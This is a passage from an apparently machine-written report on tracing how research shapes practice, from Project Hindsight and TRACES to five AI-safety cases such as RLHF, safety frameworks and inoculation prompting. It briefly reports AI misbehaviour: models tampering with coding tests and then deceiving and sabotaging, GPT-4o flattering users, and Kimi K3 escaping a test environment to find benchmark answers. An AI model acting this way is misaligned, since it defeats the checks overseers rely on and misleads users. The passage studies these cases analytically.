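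The funder should publish the whole range from 29% to 82%. It can't tell whether its grants did better or worse than the 35% median for policy influence in medicine. Asking the investigators more questions wouldn't help much, because they can't see inside the labs either. Asking lab staff about the nine hidden grants would be a better use of the money. Each reliable answer, yes or no, would narrow the range by about six percentage points.

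## Tracing backward from a decision

Backward tracing starts with something a lab already does and looks for the research behind it. The evaluator already knows that the lab adopted the practice, which a forward trace often can't establish. But the evaluator has to decide which practices to trace, how far back to go and what counts as a source, and these choices can largely determine the answer. In the 1960s, two American agencies used the method to find out how much basic research contributes to new technology, and they reached opposite conclusions.

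### Weapons and inventions

The US Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight to find out whether its research spending had been worthwhile. Teams of scientists and engineers compared each of 20 military systems, including missiles, a torpedo and a cargo aircraft, with an older system that did the same job. They listed the improvements that relied on new science or technology and traced each one back to "events". An event was a new idea together with the work that first showed it was feasible. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 710 events.

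An earlier account, Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight* (1967), explains that the gains came from many innovations working together, only 10% of which existed when engineers designed the older systems. They attributed nearly 95% of the events to a recognised defence need and 0.3%, or about two events, to undirected science, which aims to expand knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

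The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned a study of its own. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) followed five inventions back to their origins.

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting points | 20 military systems | Magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a way to study unstable molecules) |
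| Earliest events | 1945 | 1850s |
| Share of events from research with no application in mind | 0.3% | About 70% |
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |

The usual explanation for the difference is that the studies covered different periods, and Hindsight's final report supports it. Basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to appear in a weapon, but some undirected research took 20 years or more, so a study that looked back only to 1945 was bound to miss much of it. Sherwin and Isenson wrote that their results didn't cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more.

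The TRACES data give a rough idea of how much it matters how far back a study looks. About 70% of the research with no application in mind happened at least 20 years before the invention, compared with 38% of the research with a practical goal. Suppose there were 100 research events, 70 with no application in mind and 30 with a practical goal. A study that looked back only 20 years would find 21 of the 70 and about 19 of the 30, so the share with no application in mind would fall from 70% to about 53%.

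That is a large drop, but the figure is still far above 0.3%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of starting points. Hindsight's teams counted only what was new since the previous system, so they left out any science that both generations of a missile relied on. TRACES followed inventions that were new in kind, which tend to be closer to basic science. Counting events also treats them as equally important. The transistor was one of the few events that Hindsight's teams credited to basic science, and it counted the same as a better component for a single missile.

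Each agency got a result that supported its own funding. Hindsight's final report also found that the Department of Defense had directly or indirectly supported 95% of the knowledge its systems used, although it had paid for only about $10 billion of the $16 billion that Americans spent on the relevant research. The report used this finding to argue that the department should keep funding its own programmes. Neither agency was necessarily dishonest, but an evaluator of AI labs should set the period and the starting points before looking at any results. An evaluator who compared a new model's safeguards only with the previous model's, for example, would mostly find a few months of in-house engineering.

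Hindsight's researchers checked whether other people would get the same answer by having two teams trace the Mark 46 torpedo separately. One team investigated almost 40% more events than the other, and its list included about 90% of the other team's events. The breakdown by funder, cost and type of organisation was nearly the same for both. This suggests the teams applied the rules consistently, but any bias in those rules would affect both teams' results.

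Uneven records were a harder problem to solve. The team that studied the Minuteman II missile found that companies gladly supplied reports of their contributions because they hoped for more business. Government laboratories had often lost the staff and files needed to show what they had contributed. With AI, outsiders can easily find a university's paper but not a lab's unpublished notes. If the lab opens its files, the evaluator may learn a lot about what the lab's staff did but little about what they had read.

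### Heart and lung medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, doubted that lessons from weapons development applied to medicine. In *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* (1974), they also complained that people who defended basic research in reply to Hindsight kept choosing their own examples, so they asked doctors to choose instead.

*From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) describes a study that Comroe and Dripps published in 1976. Forty physicians proposed important advances in heart and lung medicine, and another 40 to 50 specialists voted for a top ten. Comroe and Dripps then worked with consultants to identify 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had required. They examined about 4,000 articles and selected 529 as essential. Of these, 62% reported basic research and 41% had no clinical aim.

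Open-heart surgery illustrates what Comroe and Dripps were looking for. The surgeon John Gibbon began work in 1934 on a machine to pump and oxygenate a patient's blood during an operation. Even a good pump would have failed if the blood had clotted. Pure, potent heparin, which prevents clotting, became available that year, and they argue that this was no coincidence. Physiologists had discovered heparin while studying how blood clots, not while trying to make heart surgery possible.

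The 62% includes research with a clinical aim, because Comroe and Dripps called research basic if it tried to explain the mechanism behind an observation, even if the researchers were studying a disease. Since only 41% of the articles had no clinical aim, at least 21% were basic research that did have one. Hindsight's researchers would probably have classed much of that research as directed. The 41% is therefore the better measure of how much research wasn't aimed at medicine.

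In 1987 Richard Smith, then an editor at the *British Medical Journal*, called Comroe and Dripps's study unscientific. They hadn't explained how they picked the first 40 physicians, how they screened the articles or whether they classified them independently. They had also declared a belief in basic research, and they made many of the judgements themselves. They did ask outside reviewers to choose essential articles from 42 of their lists. The reviewers chose an average of 8.4 per list, compared with Comroe and Dripps's 6.7, but the study didn't report how often the choices matched.

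Grant, Green and Mason tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies. Choosing the advances went fairly well. They sent a questionnaire to 1,758 people who worked in the field, and 45% replied. Mechanical ventilation came first, followed by a treatment that keeps premature babies' lungs from collapsing, and steroids given to mothers before a premature birth. (The steroids appeared on the questionnaire twice by mistake, which may have helped them.)

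The attempt failed when they looked for the research behind these advances, because they couldn't find a principled place to stop. Doctors had known about the steroids for some time but used them widely only after researchers pooled the results of several trials, so the statistical method for pooling trials seemed essential too. They also couldn't find a repeatable way to choose the key papers. They concluded that the original study was "not repeatable, reliable or valid".

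Grant, Green and Mason then tried a more mechanical method. They collected recent papers on five advances, took the 5% of references that those papers cited most often, and repeated the process until they had four generations of papers. Only 2% to 21% of the research was basic, depending on the advance. The field, the definition of basic research and the way of choosing papers had all changed, so this doesn't show that the true figure for heart medicine was below 62%. They warn against reading too much into their result, but it is good evidence that the method can change the answer by tens of percentage points.

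### The missing success rate

Even a perfect backward trace couldn't tell a funder how often research succeeds. Two different shares are easy to confuse:

Dependence on research = practices that used research ÷ practices traced

Success rate of research = papers that labs used ÷ papers published

Suppose an evaluator traces 20 safeguards and finds that 15 of them, or 75%, drew on outside research, from 30 papers in all. If the field had published 300 papers, at least 10% of them were useful, but if it had published 3,000, the figure could be as low as 1%. The trace can't show which is the case, because it leaves out research that wasn't used. Impact case studies have a similar problem, because universities choose successful projects to write about.

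Hindsight's final report admits that the project had no control group and defends this by arguing that failure is very hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service but was a rich source of technology for other systems. This is a fair warning against judging a project a failure too early, but it doesn't justify leaving failures out, because a funder can still ask whether a given lab had used a given result by a given date. A later revival of Hindsight had the same limitation. Chait, Lyons and colleagues (2007), in *Enhancing Army Science and Technology*, drew lessons from a tank, a helicopter and two missiles, all of which had reached full-scale production.

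One advantage of backward tracing over the forward method is that it can find practices with no research behind them. In the example, five of the 20 safeguards might have come from incidents or ordinary engineering, and someone who started from a list of grants would have missed them.

### How long research takes

Many claims about how slowly research reaches practice also come from backward traces. In medicine the usual figure is 17 years, and the guideline study described earlier reported the same figure. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question*, looked for every study that had measured such a lag and found 23. Few were comparable, because the studies measured different things at different points in the process.

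At least three groups have estimated a lag of 17 years, which makes the number look more reliable than it is. The estimates start and stop at different points, so they may agree by coincidence. Balas and Boren added together delays that separate studies had measured, from submitting a paper to using its findings in practice. The guideline study stopped at the fourth generation of references, and a fifth would have given a longer lag. Morris and colleagues concluded that what was known about lags was of limited use to people managing research.

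Research Impact Canada's *17 years from research to impact* reports on impact case studies from Hong Kong, where the average lag was about 12 years in clinical medicine, 19 in dentistry and 11 in Chinese medicine. Some fields outside health averaged seven. The case studies cover only successful research within a period the assessors set, so research that took much longer may have been ineligible.

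The earlier example of the language paper would have the same ambiguity. Suppose the team noticed the failures in January and published in August, and the lab began using the tests the following January and reported them in its system card that April. The lag is five months from publication to first use, eight months from publication to the card, and 15 months from the first observation to the card. Anyone comparing labs has to measure between the same two events for each, and outsiders can usually date only publication and the card.

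AI safety is also too young to show very long lags between research and adoption. Research on language-model agents didn't exist 17 years ago, so no safeguard for them can have taken 17 years to emerge from it. Averaging the lags seen so far would leave out every idea that labs will take up only in the 2030s. The average could therefore rise as the field ages, even if labs were responding just as quickly.

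### The precedent from software

Software engineering is closer to AI than medicine or missiles are. In the early 2000s SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery, began the Impact Project, in which researchers traced common tools and practices back to their origins. One team studied configuration management tools, which track changes to a program's code, and compared when ideas appeared in papers with when the same functions appeared in products.

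This approach would suit AI labs because it needs only public papers and dated product features. But showing that a paper came before a feature is only a hoop test, meaning that it is necessary for the paper to have influenced the feature but doesn't prove that it did. A lab may also have used a technique for months before anyone outside noticed, so a paper that appears to have come first may not have.

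Another team studied middleware, which lets programs on different computers work together, and concluded that it wouldn't exist in its current form without research at a number of universities and companies. That may well be true, but it is a weak claim, since almost any influence changes a product's form somehow. The team also chose a few very successful technologies to trace, and software engineering researchers were again assessing their own field's influence.

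### Safeguards on AI agents

The nearest equivalent for AI comes from a May 2026 study of agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as editing files or running commands. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared the safeguards in 21 commercial and open-source agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, with those that academics study. They sorted both into five types:

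| Safeguard | Academic papers | Systems that use it (of 21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user limits which files, sites or tools the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| The user approves individual actions | 5 | 15 |
| The user writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| The user labels which data to trust | 8 | 0 |
| Another AI model checks each action against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that companies deploy the safeguards academics neglect, and that the types academics study most aren't deployed at all. Their table doesn't support the second claim. Two-thirds of the systems use written rules, the type with the most papers, and 22 of the table's 35 papers concern types that companies have widely adopted. The last two rows show a real mismatch, but it is smaller than the abstract suggests.

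The table could also overstate the influence of research. Much of the academic work on rules proposes formal languages that a computer can enforce exactly. Claude Code and Cursor instead let users write instructions in ordinary English and rely largely on the model to follow them. The papers and the products belong to the same category, but the companies may not have used anything from the papers. Likewise, asking users for permission is a much older idea than AI agents, so tracing the approval prompts back would probably lead to ordinary computer security.

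The zeros are also hard to interpret. Users can see an approval prompt, but a company could run a second model in the background without telling anyone. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents is fairly close to the approach in the last row, though it isn't part of a product and may not check every action before it happens. The papers on that approach are also recent, so companies may not have had time to adopt it.

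The 21 systems that Wang and colleagues studied were built separately, but each company could watch what its rivals released and copy it. The systems' convergence on the same safeguards is therefore not the natural experiment that Wang and colleagues call it. The study is still useful because it counted papers on safeguards that nobody had deployed, and so included some unused research. Hindsight, TRACES, and Comroe and Dripps all left such research out.

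### Tracing the safeguards in a system card

An evaluator could apply the method to every safeguard in a lab's current system card. Unlike the citation study proposed earlier, this would start from what the lab does, so it could find research that the card doesn't cite.

1. **List the safeguards.** Count something as one safeguard if the lab could remove it and leave the rest in place. Include any that appeared in the lab's earlier cards and have since disappeared, so that the list isn't limited to survivors.
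2. **Set the limits.** Decide how far back to look and what counts as a source before starting. One workable rule is to look for the first public description of the mechanism and the first evidence that it worked on a language model.
3. **Search for research and for everything else.** Check papers, code, patents and talks, but also incidents, laws, competitors' products and standard security practice.
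4. **Look for a link to the lab.** A similar earlier paper is a candidate source. Evidence that the lab's staff used it could include a citation, shared code, a new employee from the research team or an interview.
5. **Repeat part of the work.** A second team should trace a sample of the safeguards separately, as with the torpedo, and report how far the two lists of sources overlap.

The second step matters most. Suppose the card describes a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The lab's own paper on the classifier might be a year old. That paper built on outside research on detecting harmful text, which built on spam filters and decades of statistics. All of this work contributed to the classifier, but a funder of AI safety research gains little from learning that labs depend on statistics.

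The evaluator should therefore report the result for several periods. For a card with 30 safeguards, the invented results might be:

| | Last two years | Last five years | Last ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside researchers described a similar safeguard first | 6 | 13 | 21 |
| There is also evidence that the lab used their work | 4 | 7 | 8 |

An advocate for outside research could use the same card to claim credit for 21 of the 30 safeguards, while a sceptic could concede only four. The second row is a minimum, because some of the evidence will be inside the lab. The gap between the rows shows which safeguards to ask the lab's staff about. The ten-year column has 13 safeguards with a plausible outside source but no known link, and an engineer who worked on one might be able to settle its origin in a few minutes.

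The evaluator should also record how much each safeguard matters, so that major and minor ones don't count equally. Some cards give a rough measure of this by reporting how often attacks succeed with and without a particular safeguard. If eight safeguards draw on outside research but the lab could drop all eight with little effect, the research contributed much less than the count implies. But if one of the eight is the lab's main defence, the outside idea behind it could matter more than those behind the other seven combined.

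## Five cases of AI safety research and lab decisions

Since 2017, labs have several times adopted something that safety researchers had published first, or something close to it. Five of these cases have enough public record to examine. They involve a training method, a type of company policy, a test that came too late, a technique for training models that cheat, and a decision to remove hacking material from training data. The labs' own statements establish fairly well what they did, but are much less useful for working out why they did it or whether they would have done it without the research.

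### Learning from human feedback

A system trained by reinforcement learning tries to maximise a reward, so someone has to write a formula for it. That is hard when people can recognise what they want but can't define it, as with a helpful answer. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) replaced the formula with a reward learned from human comparisons. A person watched two short clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better one. A second model learned to predict these choices by scoring each clip, and the system trained to earn high scores. The aim was to produce behaviour people prefer while asking them for as few comparisons as possible.

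If the second model gives the two clips scores of a and b, it predicts:

Probability that the person prefers the first clip = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the prediction is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices.

The researchers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and OpenAI later applied the method to language models. GPT-3 had learned to predict text, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected people's comparisons of the model's answers and used these "human preferences as a reward signal" for further training. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. When it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had used the same methods with slightly different data.

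Few links between research and a product are as clear as this one. The InstructGPT paper cites the 2017 paper as a source of its technique, and Christiano is an author of both. The InstructGPT paper appeared four years and nine months after the 2017 paper, and ChatGPT followed eight months later.

It is much harder to say what would have happened without the 2017 paper, because its method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was so useful commercially. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short note from the time, points out that a model with 1.3 billion parameters performed as well as one with 175 billion, and recommends the work even to people who care only about capabilities. A model a hundred times smaller is far cheaper to run, so OpenAI had good reason to want the technique even if it had no interest in safety.

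Christiano defends his work on RLHF in the post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In the comments, he and a critic debate what would have happened without that work. The critic thinks RLHF sped up a dangerous race by making chatbots commercially viable. They argue that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other lab focused on capabilities had built the tools for it between the two releases, excluding Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

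DeepMind is a partial counterexample, since it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. But DeepMind staff had helped write the 2017 paper, so Sparrow doesn't show that anyone would have found the method independently.

Christiano thinks someone else would probably have developed RLHF. He thinks John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. If labs had not adopted RLHF, he thinks the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. In comparisons he had seen, a later version of GPT-3.5 that used RLHF was modestly better than one that learned by imitating good answers.

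The critic replied with the example of Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that became notorious in early 2023 for its hostility to users. If Microsoft trained Sydney with the next-best method to RLHF, its failure suggests that RLHF made a large difference, but that account of its training was another commenter's guess. A third participant made the sounder point that two models can score similarly on ordinary tests and still differ greatly in how they respond to people trying to provoke them.

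Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing when they put numbers on their claims. The critic had estimated that ChatGPT led to $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought this far too high until he learned that the critic was counting $200–500 billion of investment a year, of which $10 billion is 2–5%. He preferred to ask about "moving how many dollars of investment how far forward in time". He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen. Both guesses cover only the release of ChatGPT, and how much of its effect was due to RLHF is a further guess.

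The critic also recalled that safety researchers used to defend RLHF research by saying it might not happen without them. They can't consistently say that and also call the method inevitable when blamed for its effects. If RLHF would soon have arrived anyway, its inventors deserve less credit for better-behaved models and less blame for faster progress. Evaluators should choose one counterfactual before counting benefits or harms.

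There is very strong evidence that the 2017 research shaped how OpenAI trained its main product, but no good estimate of how much sooner OpenAI began training it this way because of the research. Since OpenAI staff were involved in both the research and the training, the case provides little evidence about how labs respond to outsiders.

### From dangerous-capability tests to safety frameworks

In early 2023 a small non-profit team called ARC Evals, now METR, tested GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities, especially the ability to copy themselves to other computers and get the resources to keep running. The team then proposed that labs tie their precautions to tests like these, through what it called a responsible scaling policy. A lab would name a dangerous level of capability in advance, test for it regularly, and hold back if a model reached that level before the right safeguards were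 ready.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | ARC Evals introduces the idea, by METR's account |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first such policy |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish one, and four more join later |
| July 2025 | The EU's code of practice asks AI companies for something similar |
| December 2025 | Twelve companies have published a policy |
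| January 2026 | California's SB 53 makes a published framework compulsory for large developers |

The policies have much the same structure as the proposal. In Anthropic's policy, a capability threshold "tells us when we need to upgrade our protections". METR found thresholds of this kind in nine of the twelve policies. The legal texts are similar. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European code calls for measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that companies plan for dangers before they arrive.

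There is some evidence that labs changed their practice, beyond making commitments in their frameworks. Anthropic tested how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with tasks related to biological weapons, and it also used LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. OpenAI ran similar tests on its deep research tool and judged that, before it added safeguards, the model was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In May 2025 Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached one of the company's weapons thresholds. Anthropic had written the rule behind this decision about 20 months earlier.

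It is less certain how much of this is due to ARC Evals. The claim that it introduced the idea comes mainly from METR itself, which has an obvious interest in getting the credit. The publication dates don't settle the question. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its explanation of the concept, but ARC Evals was already working with Anthropic by then and could easily have shared the idea privately.

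Other people were also pushing labs in this direction. In May 2023, researchers led by DeepMind published a paper on testing models for extreme risks, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading labs that July. The British government then asked labs to describe their safety policies before its summit in November. Under this pressure, a lab would probably have published some kind of policy within a year even without ARC Evals.

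Labs also had a political reason to like this kind of policy. Thousands of people had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A responsible scaling policy let a lab keep training while promising to pause later, under conditions it would define. This would have appealed to a company that cared mainly about its reputation, though that doesn't make the policies insincere.

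One way to test ARC Evals' influence is to look for features of labs' policies that other sources were unlikely to supply. Autonomous replication, the danger the team knew most about, is a reasonable candidate. METR lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the dangers that policies cover most often, and says that only some policies evaluate autonomous replication. So the policies' general structure spread further than the team's speciality did. Labs may have borrowed that structure and applied it to the dangers that governments and their own staff worried about most, or several groups may have come up with it at about the same time.

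By December 2025, 19 months after the Seoul summit, eight of the 20 companies that had promised to publish a policy had still not done so.

ARC Evals very probably contributed to the design of the early frameworks and, through them, of the laws. It is much less likely that labs have safety policies only because of it. Its influence on the design still matters, because later companies and legislators tended to copy the structure of the first policies. If those policies had lacked thresholds, the laws might have lacked them too.

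### Sycophancy

Researchers published on sycophancy well before it embarrassed OpenAI. In December 2022, a team led by Anthropic staff reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back, and released its tests. In October 2023, another team led by Anthropic staff found sycophancy in five AI assistants, including two made by OpenAI. It also identified a likely cause: models learn from people's choices between answers, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is correct.

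Eighteen months later, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. OpenAI explained afterward that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The 2023 paper had described a very similar mechanism.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and in February 2025 the company's published guidelines for its models included a rule against it. So research may well have influenced the staff's thinking and even the guidelines, but it hadn't led to a test that could stop a launch.

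OpenAI responded to the incident by promising to add sycophancy tests. Less than four months after the incident, in August 2025, its system card for GPT-5 included results from one, on which GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o. The first public tests had been available for 28 months before the incident without becoming part of OpenAI's launch process.

Reading the literature might not have been enough for OpenAI to avoid the episode. The tests released in 2022 mostly checked whether a model would endorse the political or philosophical views of a user who had described themselves, so a model could pass them and still flatter users as GPT-4o did. A bad result might not have stopped the launch either, since OpenAI went ahead despite some expert testers' doubts.

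The incident is by far the best explanation for when OpenAI changed its testing. Earlier papers may have helped its staff design the new tests faster, though no particular paper is clearly their source.

### Inoculation prompting

Models sometimes learn to cheat during training. For example, a model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Developers can fix the tests, but they rarely find every loophole.

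In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour, such as getting the tests to pass by any means. The model still learns to cheat, but it learns to do so on request. When developers leave the instruction out after training, the model tends to cheat less than if it had been trained without the instruction.

Two groups published papers on inoculation prompting in October 2025. The following month, Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then began to deceive people and sabotage work in other situations. When Anthropic used the technique, telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable, the cheating mostly stopped leading to deception and sabotage. Anthropic also disclosed that it was using inoculation prompting to train Claude, and recommended it to other developers as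 a backstop.

Outsiders can't see the prompts Anthropic uses in training, so the evidence for the practice change is Anthropic's own statement. The statement is fairly believable because it implies that Claude's training sometimes rewards cheating, which a company wouldn't invent to impress people.

The evidence that published research caused the change is weaker. Only about a month separates the papers from Anthropic's statement, and Anthropic could have started using the technique before either paper came out. Anthropic researchers also helped write one of the papers. Most likely, the idea developed among people inside and close to the company, who then wrote it up.

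Two groups published at nearly the same time, so probably neither paper was essential. Other labs could have copied the technique with almost no effort, since it only requires changing some prompts. Finding out whether they did would be a better test of the papers' influence than anything Anthropic has disclosed about itself.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi's training data

In October 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training, and the company promised to publish the new model's weights by 4 November. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws during this training. The company traced the skill to security material mixed into the general data for an intermediate stage of training, and to a set of security tasks in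 the reinforcement learning that followed. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

To measure the effect, Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Moonshot also tested a version that had trained without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds the company's figures for two other models:

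| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts removed 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that the model would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth. The released model is still very good at hacking, as Maier also emphasises, but the cuts moved it from ahead of DeepSeek's open model to slightly behind it. This fits Moonshot's stated aim, reported in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review.

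Labs rarely publish a comparison of the same model with and without a safeguard. This one shows roughly what the model could have done if Moonshot had kept the data, so it is a counterfactual for the safeguard. It doesn't show what Moonshot would have done if nobody had published research on filtering data.

The most relevant paper is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, UK AISI and elsewhere. They filtered text related to biological threats out of a model's training data and then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text), which appears to be more than related studies had tried. Harmless further training didn't restore the knowledge either. However, attacks on the model's internal workings were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, and combining filtering with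 other safeguards gave stronger protection.

These results matter particularly for a company like Moonshot because anyone can retrain its open models to stop them refusing requests. A safeguard that survives retraining is therefore more useful in those models than in a closed product. The paper appeared 14 months before Moonshot's announcement, early enough to have influenced it.

But there is no known link between *Deep Ignorance* and Moonshot's filtering. The paper concerns biological knowledge, whereas Moonshot was trying to limit a practical skill. The researchers filtered data for the first and longest stage of training, while Moonshot filtered data for two later stages. The paper's most distinctive idea was to check whether someone could undo the filtering by retraining the model. A team borrowing from the paper would probably have wanted to run that check, but Maier's account of the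 announcement doesn't mention one. This is only weak evidence against a link, since Moonshot could have run the check privately. Removing dangerous material from training data is also a fairly obvious idea, which engineers could have thought of once they saw where the skill came from.

Several other events could explain the decision:

- **Government tests.** The British and American institutes had evaluated Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with exploits and cyberattacks without objecting.
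- **An incident.** K3 attracted criticism in August 2026 after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.
- **American pressure.** In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, which gave the company a reason to look responsible.
- **Chinese rules.** About a week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help to find software flaws.

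The Chinese proposal probably came too late, because unless Moonshot knew about the rules in advance, it would have had only about a week to remove the data, train the model and run the comparison. The other three came early enough. The government tests seem the most interesting candidate, because they exposed the same kind of problem that Moonshot then tried to reduce. If they prompted the cuts, safety research influenced Moonshot after all, through tests of its own model rather than a paper on data filtering.

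An evaluator should record this as a well-described change in training with no established source. *Deep Ignorance* is relevant and came before the change, so it may have influenced it, but three other explanations are also possible.

### How much commercial incentives explain

The sceptical argument that labs would have acted anyway, because it was profitable, is strongest for training on human feedback, which made a better and cheaper product. But incentives alone don't explain when it was adopted. OpenAI had as much reason to want a helpful chatbot in 2018 as in 2022, but its language models weren't yet good enough to benefit much from it.

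Christiano accepts a version of this point in the comments on his post. He had expected some more ambitious methods that build on human feedback to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He finds the most convincing argument against his own impact to be that researchers could have waited until bigger models made such work easy, and spent the time on something else. If so, model size did more than the research or the profit motive to determine when labs could use these methods.

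Trial users liked the sycophantic model, which gave the lab a commercial reason to launch it, and the public backlash gave the lab a commercial reason to withdraw it. Commercial incentives therefore don't explain much here, because they would have explained the opposite decisions equally well. A useful theory has to predict in advance which incentive will be stronger. One plausible version is that labs respond to what they can measure before a launch and to embarrassment afterwards. If so, a published test will have little effect until someone makes its result part of the launch decision.

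Safety frameworks are easy to publish but can be expensive to follow. If incentives dominate lab decisions, labs should adopt frameworks readily and then loosen the most burdensome clauses. The weakening of pause pledges by four leading labs fits this prediction well. Anthropic's stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 fit it less well, because they use computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. But Anthropic also markets itself as the careful lab, which gave it an incentive to follow its own rule.

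Moonshot gave up some hacking ability but kept the coding skills that most customers pay for. Inoculation prompting requires labs to give up almost nothing. So both cases are consistent with labs caring about safety, but also with labs adopting safeguards only when they lose little by doing so.

Separating the two would require a case in which a lab accepted a large cost because of a research finding, without pressure from an incident, a law or a customer. None of the five clearly qualifies. Anyone who claims that research has a lot of influence on expensive decisions should be able to name such a case, though the lack of a clear one here doesn't prove that the influence is small.

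### The five cases compared

Each lag below is the time from the first relevant publication to the first public evidence that a lab had changed what it did, unless the table gives another end point.

| Case | Lag | Kind of trace | Where the research came from | Counterfactual claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | 4 years 9 months | A citation for the method, and a shared author | Inside OpenAI and DeepMind | Moderate for an earlier date, weak for anything more |
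| Safety frameworks | Less than a year to the first policy, and over two years to a law | METR's own account, and similar structure | Mostly outside | Moderate for the design, weak for having a policy at all |
| Sycophancy | 32 months, with an incident in between | OpenAI's account of the incident | Outside OpenAI, but led by a rival lab | Very weak |
| Inoculation prompting | About a month, or possibly less than zero | Anthropic's statement that it uses the technique | Both inside and outside Anthropic | Weak for either paper alone, unclear for the two together |
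| Kimi's training data | 14 months, if there is a link | None to any research | Unknown | None that the evidence supports |

The link between research and a lab's decision is best documented in the case where the research was most clearly the lab's own. None of the five cases involves outside research whose influence is as well documented as that of CAISI's testers, who reported security holes to OpenAI.

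Like impact case studies, these five cases can't show how often labs use safety research, because they leave out the papers that labs ignored. Four of the five mainly concern OpenAI or Anthropic, which publish more about their safety work than most competitors.

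## Asking practitioners

The documents don't show why the labs in these five cases acted as they did. An evaluator could ask Moonshot's engineers, a few of whom probably know whether anyone there had read *Deep Ignorance* before the company cut hacking material from its training data.

Staff can describe influences that nobody wrote down, such as a conversation at a conference that made an engineer distrust a test. They can also describe research that the lab considered and rejected. Suppose a team reads about a new safeguard, builds it, finds that it makes the product too slow and drops it. Every method described so far would miss this, because the lab didn't cite the research or change what it does. Staff can also say who brought an idea into the lab, which matters when a researcher arrives from a university with several years of unpublished know-how.

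### Research managers in industry

The best-known survey of this kind asked about products. *Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1991) surveyed top research executives at a random sample of 76 major American firms in seven industries. It asked what share of the new products their firms launched between 1975 and 1985 would have been impossible to develop, or delayed by a year or more, without academic research from the 15 years before launch. It also asked about products the firms could have developed anyway, but only with much more time and money.

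| Industry | Impossible or much delayed without the research | Developed with very substantial help from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs | 27% | 17% |
| Instruments | 16% | 5% |
| Metals | 13% | 9% |
| Information processing | 11% | 17% |
| Electrical equipment | 6% | 3% |
| Chemicals | 4% | 4% |
| Oil | 1% | 1% |
| Average | 11% | 8% |

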